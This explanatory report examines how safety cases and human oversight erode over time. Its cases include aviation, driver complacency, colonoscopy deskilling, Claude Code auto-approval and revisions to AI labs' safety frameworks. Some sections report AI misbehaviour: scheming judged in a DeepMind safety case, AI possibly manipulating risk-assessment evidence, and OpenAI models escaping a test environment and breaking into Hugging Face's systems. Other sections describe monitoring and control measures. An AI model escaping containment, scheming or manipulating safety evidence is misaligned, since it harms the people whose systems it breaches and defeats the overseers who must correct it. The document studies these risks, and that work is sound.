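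*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames "grossly insufficient oversight" and regulatory capture, meaning that the regulator, the FAA, had come to serve Boeing. According to Plane & Pilot's summary of the findings, *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts.

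Delegation left the FAA dependent on Boeing for its understanding of the aircraft, much as NASA's warrant holders depended on the projects' engineers. A single certification can't show whether this form of oversight once worked better. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted, but said it was unclear whether the agency's current oversight could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's delegated unit.

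### Keeping a safety case current

Engineers have since worked on safety cases that respond to evidence from operation. UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators, each of which links a claim in the safety case to a measurement and a threshold. For example, a safety case might include the claim that a car will almost always pass cyclists at a distance of at least two meters. If the fleet's records show closer passes more often than the threshold allows, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

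Many monitors report only whether the system has violated a limit, as *CUBICS* (2026) points out, and give no estimate of how likely a failure has become. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) instead uses evidence from operation to raise or lower confidence in each claim. Subjective logic divides a judgment into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its usual form, with *r* observations supporting a claim and *s* against it:

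belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose a hospital's safety case includes the claim that radiologists check a model's answers, and 950 spot checks in a row confirm it. The hospital then cuts staff, and in 20 of the next 50 spot checks, no radiologist had checked the answer. Belief in the claim is still 0.98 when calculated from all 1,000 spot checks, but using only the last 50, belief is 0.58 and disbelief is 0.38. A safety case that never discards old evidence will therefore be slow to reflect a change in practice.

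A violated threshold doesn't always lead people to change the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, recommends finding the root cause first. It says engineers may often need to adjust the indicator's threshold or the assumptions behind it early in a vehicle's commercial life. Such adjustments are reasonable when the threshold was based on a guess, but someone outside the project should have to approve any looser threshold. Otherwise, the threshold could slip as NASA's O-ring standard did.

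Some developers have connected monitoring to reassessment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews systems in which a change in operating conditions can trigger the collection of new safety evidence and a reevaluation. One system combines an automotive safety case with a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. In another, clinical administrators review cases where the model's performance has dropped. Assumptions about staffing would need a separate check.

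### Safety cases for frontier AI

A further reason for AI developers to update safety cases is that the system itself may keep changing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification, with AI systems that developers retrain, combine with other models or give new tools. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed applying UL 4600's indicators to such systems and using software to identify which safety-case claims need revision.

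*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's 2025 argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the company, such harm would require both stealth at the level of top humans and awareness of the model's own situation, and tests suggested that the model fell short. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case.

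The company expected its argument to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but gave no measurable condition under which the argument would stop being valid. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers were meanwhile trying to improve planning, situational awareness and other abilities whose absence made the model safe, because these abilities make a model more useful. The review appeared in April 2026, long after the four months had passed.

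The safety case covered "internal deployment," and the reviewers could not tell whether that meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. If use spread from Google DeepMind to the rest of Google, nobody could say whether the model was still in the setting the safety case covered. The reviewers also describe how staff who rely too much on one model could let their defenses weaken, which a more capable successor could exploit.

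They recommend stating in advance which model versions, settings and capability levels a case covers, and which events will reopen it, such as a model update, a jump in capability, wider deployment or new information about threats. They warn that without such conditions, even a well-constructed case "degrades silently." They were unsure whether the company had used this case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, so their criticisms may hold it to a stricter standard than its authors intended.

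### Expiry dates and stop conditions

A trigger works only if someone notices the event and acts on it. An expiry date requires use to stop unless someone renews the safety case, so forgetting to renew it leads to a halt. But managers can extend expiry dates. The RAF repeatedly postponed the Nimrod's retirement, and the lost aircraft would probably have been out of service by 2006 if its replacement had arrived on time.

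Regular reviews also lose value if reviewers become less careful. Suppose an operating assumption fails at a random moment, reviews take place every T months, and each review has probability *p* of discovering the failure. The average time until someone finds it is

D = T × (1/p − 1/2)

| Chance that a review finds the failure | Average delay with yearly reviews | Average delay with quarterly reviews |
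|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 4.5 months |
| 20% | 54 months | 13.5 months |

If a company replaced careful yearly reviews with hasty quarterly ones and *p* fell from 90 to 20 percent, the average delay would nearly double despite four times as many reviews. The formula assumes that each review is independent of the others, but reviewers who all believe the system is "safe anyway" may miss the same failure every time.

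Stopping a service completely is expensive, which tempts managers to ignore a condition that requires it. They are more likely to enforce a limit that lets the service keep running. After the *Thresher* sank, the Navy limited each submarine's depth and maneuvers until it had passed an independent recertification. An AI developer could similarly remove a model's access to certain tools, or require a second human reviewer, until someone had renewed the safety case.

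### What the law requires when only the context changes

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to put it through a conformity assessment before selling it and again after any "substantial modification." The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

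A hospital that halves the number of radiologists checking a model has not changed the AI system, so the definition does not call for a new assessment unless the hospital also gives the model a new purpose. The Act counts the context and conditions of use as part of a system's intended purpose, but only as the provider describes them. If the provider's instructions required a radiologist to check every scan, a hospital that stopped checking would breach its duty to follow them, but this would not automatically require a new assessment.

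After a system is sold, the Act requires its provider to collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its life and to keep risk management up to date. Organizations using the system must give trained people the authority to oversee it. These organizations must also suspend use and tell the provider if they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk.

Public bodies and some companies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and update the assessment if they consider that the circumstances have changed. The update rule comes closest to requiring a review when only the context changes, but it relies on the user's own judgment and doesn't require anyone to test the system again.

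The Act set August 2, 2026, as the start date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private company could therefore keep an old system outside these rules for years while its staff, users and workload all changed.

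The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, does cover changes in context. Companies that sign it agree to update a model's safety report when something materially undermines their reasons for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems.

American medical-device rules make a distinction similar to the AI Act's. A manufacturer generally needs new clearance after a significant change to a device or a major change in its intended use, but not when a hospital employs fewer people to supervise the device.

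### Evidence that would favor each side

At NASA, on the Nimrod and at the FAA, important controls were weak before anyone could observe them decay. A fairer test of whether controls last would start with competent reviewers. Researchers could randomly assign some to be paid from a budget controlled by the project they review, and others to work for an outside body with the power to halt it. Each year the researchers would plant 50 false assumptions in copies of safety cases and count how many each group found. If a group found 45 in the first year and 35 in the fifth, the decline would be unlikely to be due to chance.

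Leveson's position would gain support if the independent reviewers kept finding the errors while the others got worse at it. Dekker's doubts about designed controls would look stronger if both groups declined at the same rate while their paperwork stayed in order. Rasmussen would expect performance to hold while managers kept investing in it and to slip when they turned to other priorities. The Navy may already have relevant evidence in SUBSAFE's audit findings and waivers from years when defense budgets fell.

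Dekker's remedy needs a separate test because an organization's ability to notice trouble and recover could also decay. Researchers could disable a safeguard in a simulator without warning the crew, time how long they take to notice and respond, and repeat the exercise at the same organizations several years later.

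## How users and operators change around an AI system that stays the same

The safety case for an AI system usually relies on its users as well as its software. Users have to keep the skill to work without the system, watch it while it runs, check what it does, and use it only for what its developers tested. Any of these operating assumptions can become false while the software stays the same. Researchers have looked for such changes among doctors, drivers and programmers, but the software also changed in several of their studies, and few of the studies could measure harm.

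### Keeping the skill to work without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. If the software fails, patients depend on the doctor's own ability to find adenomas.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centers introduced it in late 2021. The doctors still did many examinations unaided after the change because a trial at the centers randomly switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The comparison leaves out each center's first 100 examinations after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

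| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31 percent lower than before.

Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done with the AI off, so a change in the software cannot directly explain the fall. But random assignment only made AI days comparable with other days, not the later period with the earlier one. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which left the centers free to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025)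 that this extra work, rather than the AI, might explain the result. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether doctors were rushing.

The doctors also found adenomas less often on AI days than they had before the AI arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Across both kinds of day, the detection rate fell from 28.4 to 24.0 percent. Extra work or a different mix of patients could explain a fall on both kinds of day. So could reliance on the AI, if the software made up for only part of the attention the doctors had lost. An unusually good quarter also tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, and the center with the highest initial rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest fall, 12 percentage points.

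There is no sign yet that patients were harmed. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, at about the same rate per examination in both periods. They found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight afterwards. Two periods are also too few to show whether the decline would have continued.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists this finding as the only direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. All of them used version 2 of the same software. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

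| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate was also higher after they stopped using it than before they started, but most of that difference disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few of the later examinations. For the experienced doctors, the results make a fall of more than 24 percent in the odds of detection unlikely, so they are hard to reconcile with the 31 percent fall in Poland.

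Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days of the same week, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Their measure also left out small polyps, and the number of advanced adenomas in Poland held steady, so doctors there may mainly have missed the less dangerous growths. If the problem is temporary reliance rather than lost skill, the risk is greatest when the software fails unexpectedly.

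Some doctors may even improve. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, and the doctors who were already good at it got better, though doctors may improve over three years anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. The study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain much of the result.

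### Keeping watch on the road

Partial automation controls a car's speed and steering, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation. In a trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, volunteers spent four weeks driving Volvo S90s with a partial automation system called Pilot Assist. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the first ten drivers were visibly disengaged more than twice as often by the end of the month as when they started using the system.

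Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed that group in *Rinse and repeat* and added two more, for a total of 29 drivers. They used video of highway driving to measure how much of the time drivers were using their hands and eyes for something other than driving, such as a phone or a sandwich.

| Group | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Distracted driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Distracted driving manually, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
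|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 0.6 |
| C | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 7.9 |

Volvo dealers updated Pilot Assist twice during the research, but Reagan and colleagues grouped drivers by the version they had used, so the AI stayed the same within each group. Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than when they drove manually, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it.

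But these figures come from very little driving. In the last two weeks, group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes and group A for about an hour. Group A's overall increase could be due to chance. Group C used the system far more and was distracted about a third of the time from the start, so it shows no clear trend. Its drivers had newer software, spent more time on highways and received training that emphasized the benefits of automation. Any of these could explain why they relaxed sooner.

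It is also unclear whether the extra distraction made driving more dangerous. At the same level of distraction, a driver should be safer in a car that steers itself than in one that does not. Reagan and colleagues think the net effect depends on whether the steering support outweighs the additional distraction. Rasmussen would have expected drivers to use up at least part of the added safety margin.

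### Learning how long the warnings allow

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports on 14 people who were observed driving a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Autopilot displays an alert when it detects no small movements of the steering wheel. If the driver does not respond, it normally adds sounds, then slows the car and locks the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

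| Week | Alerts that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

The drivers learned how long they could ignore the wheel before the warnings became unpleasant. They had fewer long lapses but more short ones. The drop in long lapses was probably an improvement, because a crash becomes more likely the longer a driver is disengaged. Around the first-stage alerts, however, the time they spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and the time they spent looking away from the road also grew. A manager who counted only lockouts would conclude that the drivers had become much safer, while one who counted only first-stage alerts would conclude that they had become less safe.

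One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects that person's behavior. The AI also changed during the study. Tesla's cars ran 12 software versions, and Mueller and colleagues did not examine whether the updates affected behavior. They also did not measure whether the changes in attention led to crashes.

### Uber's test operation in Tempe

The volunteers in these trials decided for themselves how closely to watch. Uber employed people to watch its self-driving test cars, and it decided how many to put in each car and how closely to supervise them.

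On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with a driving system it was still developing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The operator had been watching a video on her phone. Transport Topics (2019) reports that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes and looked back at the road about one second before the impact.

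Uber had weakened its supervision of operators. According to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, the company had removed a second operator from its test cars, and managers could review operators' behavior afterwards but rarely did. With one person in the car and little review, a lapse in attention could easily go unnoticed.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. NTSB (2019) told a Senate committee that this removed a layer of protection because Uber had not replaced the full capabilities of those systems. Uber's own system could not brake immediately in an emergency and relied on the operator to brake. Volvo simulated the accident 20 times, and its car avoided the collision in 17 of them, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

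The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Either safeguard might have saved Herzberg, but Uber had removed one and left the other to a single person.

The fatal Uber crash in Tempe is a poor example of people becoming complacent around an unchanged AI system, because Uber was still developing its software and had disabled the Volvo's own protections. Removing the second operator was a single decision, not a gradual trend, and the findings on supervision describe a missing check rather than a measured decline in attention. The changes to the staffing and the vehicle both contributed to the danger, but one accident cannot show how much each added.

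The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency" as contributing factors. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to treating the operator as the main cause. The test route had become routine after 72 runs, and he considers a loss of vigilance inevitable in those conditions.

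Green's objection is sound as advice to an employer, although "inevitable" may be too strong, since ten of the 14 drivers in the Tesla trial never had a lockout. A company with many operators should expect some of them to stop watching, and it can't know in advance which ones. A second operator or regular checks of the recordings would have given Uber some protection whoever was at the wheel. Uber introduced a safety management system after the crash.

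### Reviewing what an agent does

Programmers who use AI agents can decide in advance how much of the work to check. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default it asks the user to approve each action, but the user can let it act without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who have had around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

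Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as steadily growing trust, but adds that some users may simply be changing a default setting they never liked. Users with the most sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the beginning than those with few. The study, published in February 2026, covers users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Following the same users from their first session would show how much each of them changed.

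In the longest Claude Code sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The AI changed during this period, but Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only reason. That inference is fair, though users may also have been giving the agent longer tasks.

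Users can approve more actions automatically without reducing their oversight. A user who carefully reads only 20 of every 100 approval requests and clicks through the rest will catch about a fifth of the agent's bad actions. If she later turns on automatic approval but follows the agent's progress closely enough to notice half of its bad actions, her oversight has improved in one respect. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes experienced users working somewhat like this, letting the agent continue and stepping in when something seems unusual.

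The rise in interruptions is consistent with this explanation, but it could have another cause. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one when the agent asks, so they have less reason to interrupt. Some of the extra interruptions may therefore replace rejections, with users paying no more attention than before.

An approval request lets the user prevent a mistake, whereas an interruption may come after the mistake and stop only what follows. The delay hardly matters for an edit the user can undo, but it matters a great deal for deleted data or a sent email. A team could approve edits automatically and keep manual approval for actions it cannot reverse.

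None of these figures measures whether more harmful actions got past users as they gained experience. A company could test this by planting errors, as in the example of the insurer's letters, and comparing how many the same users stopped in their tenth and five-hundredth sessions. If experienced users stopped as many as before, in time to prevent damage, the extra automatic approval would not have reduced their safety margin.

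### Staying within the tested use

Doctors began using pacemakers in children although engineers had analyzed the hazards only for adults. An AI system could likewise spread to new users or tasks, but well-documented cases in which the software stayed the same are hard to find. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is a partial example.

About 14 percent of the AI-assisted examinations in that trial, 250 out of 1,739, were of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. The trial included these patients because they are part of ordinary practice, but Pedersen and colleagues note that other studies exclude them. Their precancerous tissue can look different, and the software may not have been trained to recognize it. Success in those other studies is therefore weak evidence that the software works for these patients.

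In this case, the software was used on a less-tested group of patients, but there is no record of its use gradually spreading to them. The software version was fixed, and these patients were already about 15 percent of the total before the AI was introduced. The published detection rates for them combine examinations with and without AI, so they don't show whether the software helped these patients or led doctors to miss something.

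The Volvo trial has better evidence of a change over time, although the users and the basic task stayed the same. Volvo designed Pilot Assist for drivers who mostly keep at least one hand on the wheel. Drivers in group A had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 percent of their Pilot Assist time in the first two weeks and 6.2 percent in the last two. Group B almost never took both hands off, and group C did so only slightly more in the second half of the trial. Reagan and colleagues say the effect of hands-free driving on safety is unknown. They also cite interviews in which some Tesla owners described defeating the sensors meant to keep their hands on the wheel.

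Designers can sometimes prevent use outside the tested conditions. The Volvo manual describes Pilot Assist as mainly for highways with an even flow of traffic, but the system does not use the car's location to restrict where drivers can turn it on. Such a restriction would make it much harder for drivers to use the system off highways. The colonoscopy software would need the patient's diagnosis before it could warn a doctor that it had not been tested on similar cases.

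## Are AI developers drifting from their own safety standards?

AI developers write their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They also run most of the required tests and can change the rules. If a developer were going through what Vaughan called the normalization of deviance, the signs should appear in how it revises its rules and responds to warnings.

### The case for drift

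*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers have the same four weaknesses that preceded *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakened independent oversight. In the paper's view, each accident mainly illustrates one of these weaknesses, while the leading AI companies have all four at once.

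AI developers are under pressure from commercial rivals and from governments that treat AI as a matter of national security, so an evaluation that might delay a release becomes an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has reversed, as it did at NASA, so that people who urge caution now have to prove the danger. Their evidence for this change is thin, because three of the four works they cite for it date from 2014 to 2018, years before ChatGPT, and can't be evidence of what has happened inside these companies since.

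Their argument about past success is stronger. When a model passes its tests and no catastrophe follows its release, the company gains confidence in both the model and the tests. But tests find only the problems their designers thought to look for, and each new model is more capable than the earlier ones whose record is supposed to show that it is safe. Similarly, the shuttle's 24 successful flights were weak evidence that a cold launch would be safe.

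As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues point out that safety researchers, product teams and executives work with different information. A team that attacks a model to find its weaknesses may document a serious problem but lack the authority to stop the release. Barkett and colleagues also cite researchers who left OpenAI and publicly criticized it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jan Leike. These accounts deserve attention, but satisfied employees rarely publish testimony. Leike was also an executive, and he complained that products had taken priority over safety. This suggests that he disagreed with people who had heard the concerns, more than that the concerns failed to reach them.

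Barkett and colleagues consider the loss of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four. Developers define, conduct and enforce their own evaluations, much as Boeing's employees did certification work for the FAA. Expertise also accumulates inside the companies, so outsiders fall further behind every year. Yet they also describe AI governance as "embryonic," which suggests there was little oversight to lose. The situation is closer to Walkerton's, where the safety margin was thin from the start.

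The four mechanisms make drift more likely, but a company can have all four and still maintain its safety margin. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that "consistency is not proof" and that the same facts would also fit organizations learning under difficult conditions.

### When AI does the safety work

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a form of drift that none of the older industries faced. In its account, teams begin by using AI for low-risk jobs such as documentation and testing small pieces of code. The results are good, so the teams give the model more freedom and check it less. They then hand it work that senior engineers used to do. Eventually the model writes most new software or runs large parts of the research on its successors.

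By then the staff may no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice that something has gone wrong. The reviewers call this a functional loss of control, and they think it could happen even with a fully aligned model. The code that tests new models for danger is one of the most critical places this could happen, because an unnoticed error there could affect the verdict on every later model.

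The reviewers judged such scenarios "highly plausible" without robust oversight. They developed the scenarios by brainstorming, with little access to Google DeepMind, and did not observe them there. Other developers expect to rely on AI in this way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) considers a stage at which AI systems might do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

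A company could check for this by planting errors in a copy of the testing code once a year and asking its engineers to find them without using AI.

### What counts as a departure

NASA's engineers at first regarded any O-ring damage as a sign of danger, so they had a standard of their own to drift from. AI has no comparable accepted standard. The earliest company rules were partly guesses, and dropping a bad guess does not reduce a safety margin. Anthropic, for example, once treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger protections. It says it chose this trigger to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In 2024 it decided that the ability, at the level first considered, did not call for those protections.

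Developers are also more open about risk than NASA or Boeing was. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published safety policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Barkett and colleagues concede that the field knows far more about its dangers than those older organizations did at a similar stage. But they argue that knowing about a risk does not stop normalization if the organization stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

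The lack of a standard makes drift harder to demonstrate, but it doesn't make AI development safer. A company can follow an unchanged rule and still lose safety margin because its models become more capable. For example, a test environment strong enough to contain last year's model may not contain this year's. Comparing the company's current rules with its first rulebook would not reveal this loss.

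### What OpenAI knew in May 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking ability when they escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Events in the months before the break-in show how OpenAI handled a warning, something outsiders rarely get to see.

*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from published reports. An internal team at OpenAI noticed problematic behavior by late May, but the company did not respond adequately. On July 4 the continuing activity caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and was running evaluations again by July 8. The break-in followed within days. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI connected it to its own model on July 20.

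Lemieux and Abouzeid do not identify the team or say whom it told. They write at one point that escalation did not produce an adequate response, and at another that nobody escalated the warning. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* supports the second account, reporting that OpenAI teams failed to raise alarms. The case resembles structural secrecy if the warning never left the team, but it would be closer to normalization if managers received the warning and decided the risk was acceptable.

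The reason for restarting the evaluations is just as important. Lemieux and Abouzeid say the evaluations resumed after a partial fix, but they don't say what the people in charge believed about the fix. Those people may have seen the problem as a broken service that needed repair, as NASA's managers saw the foam strike on *Columbia* as a maintenance matter. A written record of the decision could confirm or rule this out.

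Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that normalization of deviance "remains a hypothesis." They examined one incident each at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which cannot show that people at any of them repeatedly accepted the same warning. They also looked only at incidents that someone had noticed and disclosed, and had no cases in which a similar warning led to a prompt halt.

Leveson's concept of asynchronous evolution explains part of the failure, even if no one had grown used to danger. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the models its own staff used and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the highest risk. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools, and it had not extended the protections on its products to internal evaluations. As models became better at hacking, those evaluations became more dangerous, but the controls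 on them did not keep up. This doesn't excuse the response in May, when a team had already seen evidence of trouble.

OpenAI later responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and in mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI's technical report on the incident also describes centralizing its incident response. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that two outside firms published their own reports the same day, though some matters remained undisclosed.

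This is good evidence that OpenAI can learn from an accident. NASA also spent heavily on safety after *Challenger*, but its controls weakened over the following decade. A better test of OpenAI's new rules will be how often staff pause work in a year when nothing has gone wrong.

### How the frameworks have changed

A safety framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping people with basic training make biological weapons, and the protections a model needs once it has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind (2024) published its own the following May.

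The table lists the main changes from then until August 2026. A change counts as stricter if it mainly adds or strengthens a duty and looser if it mainly removes or narrows one. "Unclear" covers changes that do both or whose effect is hard to judge. The last column gives a rival's model release or other move from around the same time.

| Date | Framework | Main change | Direction | Company's reason | Rival event |
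|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 15, 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed testing rules; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Unclear | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | OpenAI's o1-preview, Sept. 12 |
| Feb. 4, 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Covers models that deceptively appear to share their developers' aims | Stricter | Framework should evolve with research | DeepSeek's R1, Jan. 20 |
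| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Unclear | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25 |
| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Persuasion dropped; "high risk" models allowed with safeguards; exception if a rival goes first | Looser | Sharper focus on the risks that matter most | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25 |
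| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | The threats in question don't require it | OpenAI's o3, April 16 |
| Sept. 22, 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | New threshold for harmful manipulation; fuller risk assessment | Stricter | Match measures to the severity of the risk | OpenAI's GPT-5, Aug. 7 |
| Feb. 24, 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No more unconditional promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards; regular public risk reports | Looser | Pausing alone might not make the world safer | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Feb. 5 |
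| April 17, 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Earlier tracking of some risks; higher security standard against misuse | Stricter | Act before a risk becomes critical | Anthropic 3.0, Feb. 24 |
| April 2–May 26, 2026 | Anthropic 3.1–3.3 | A trust that oversees the company can demand outside review; definitions revised | Stricter | Clearer wording, closer match to the threats | Google DeepMind 3.1, April 17 |
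| May 28, 2026 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Explains how existing practices meet new laws | Unclear | Legal requirements in California and the EU | Anthropic 3.3, May 26 |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Fewer staff sure to see full risk reports; narrower threshold for automated research; redactions must be disclosed | Looser | Sensitive information; threshold hard to define | OpenAI's legal framework, May 28 |
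| Aug. 18, 2026 | OpenAI (practice only) | Wider monitoring; a revised framework promised | Stricter | The Hugging Face incident and a new model's hacking ability | Anthropic's report on its own incidents, July 30 |

The three companies have moved in different directions. Google DeepMind's revisions mostly added duties, but Google DeepMind (2025) says that version 3.0 "sharpened" its threshold definitions, which could leave some models below the thresholds. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says that the 2026 security standard added measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. A year earlier, Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by one of its own standards.

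OpenAI's 2025 revision is harder to judge than the table suggests, though the exception for rivals is its clearest loosening. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises stronger requirements for sufficiently reducing risks. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk." That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so now allowing the release of "high risk" models with safeguards may be a smaller change than it sounds. An outside assessment, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version much better at addressing the danger of misaligned models inside the company, but too vague about safeguards to be much of a commitment.

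### When practice misses the rule

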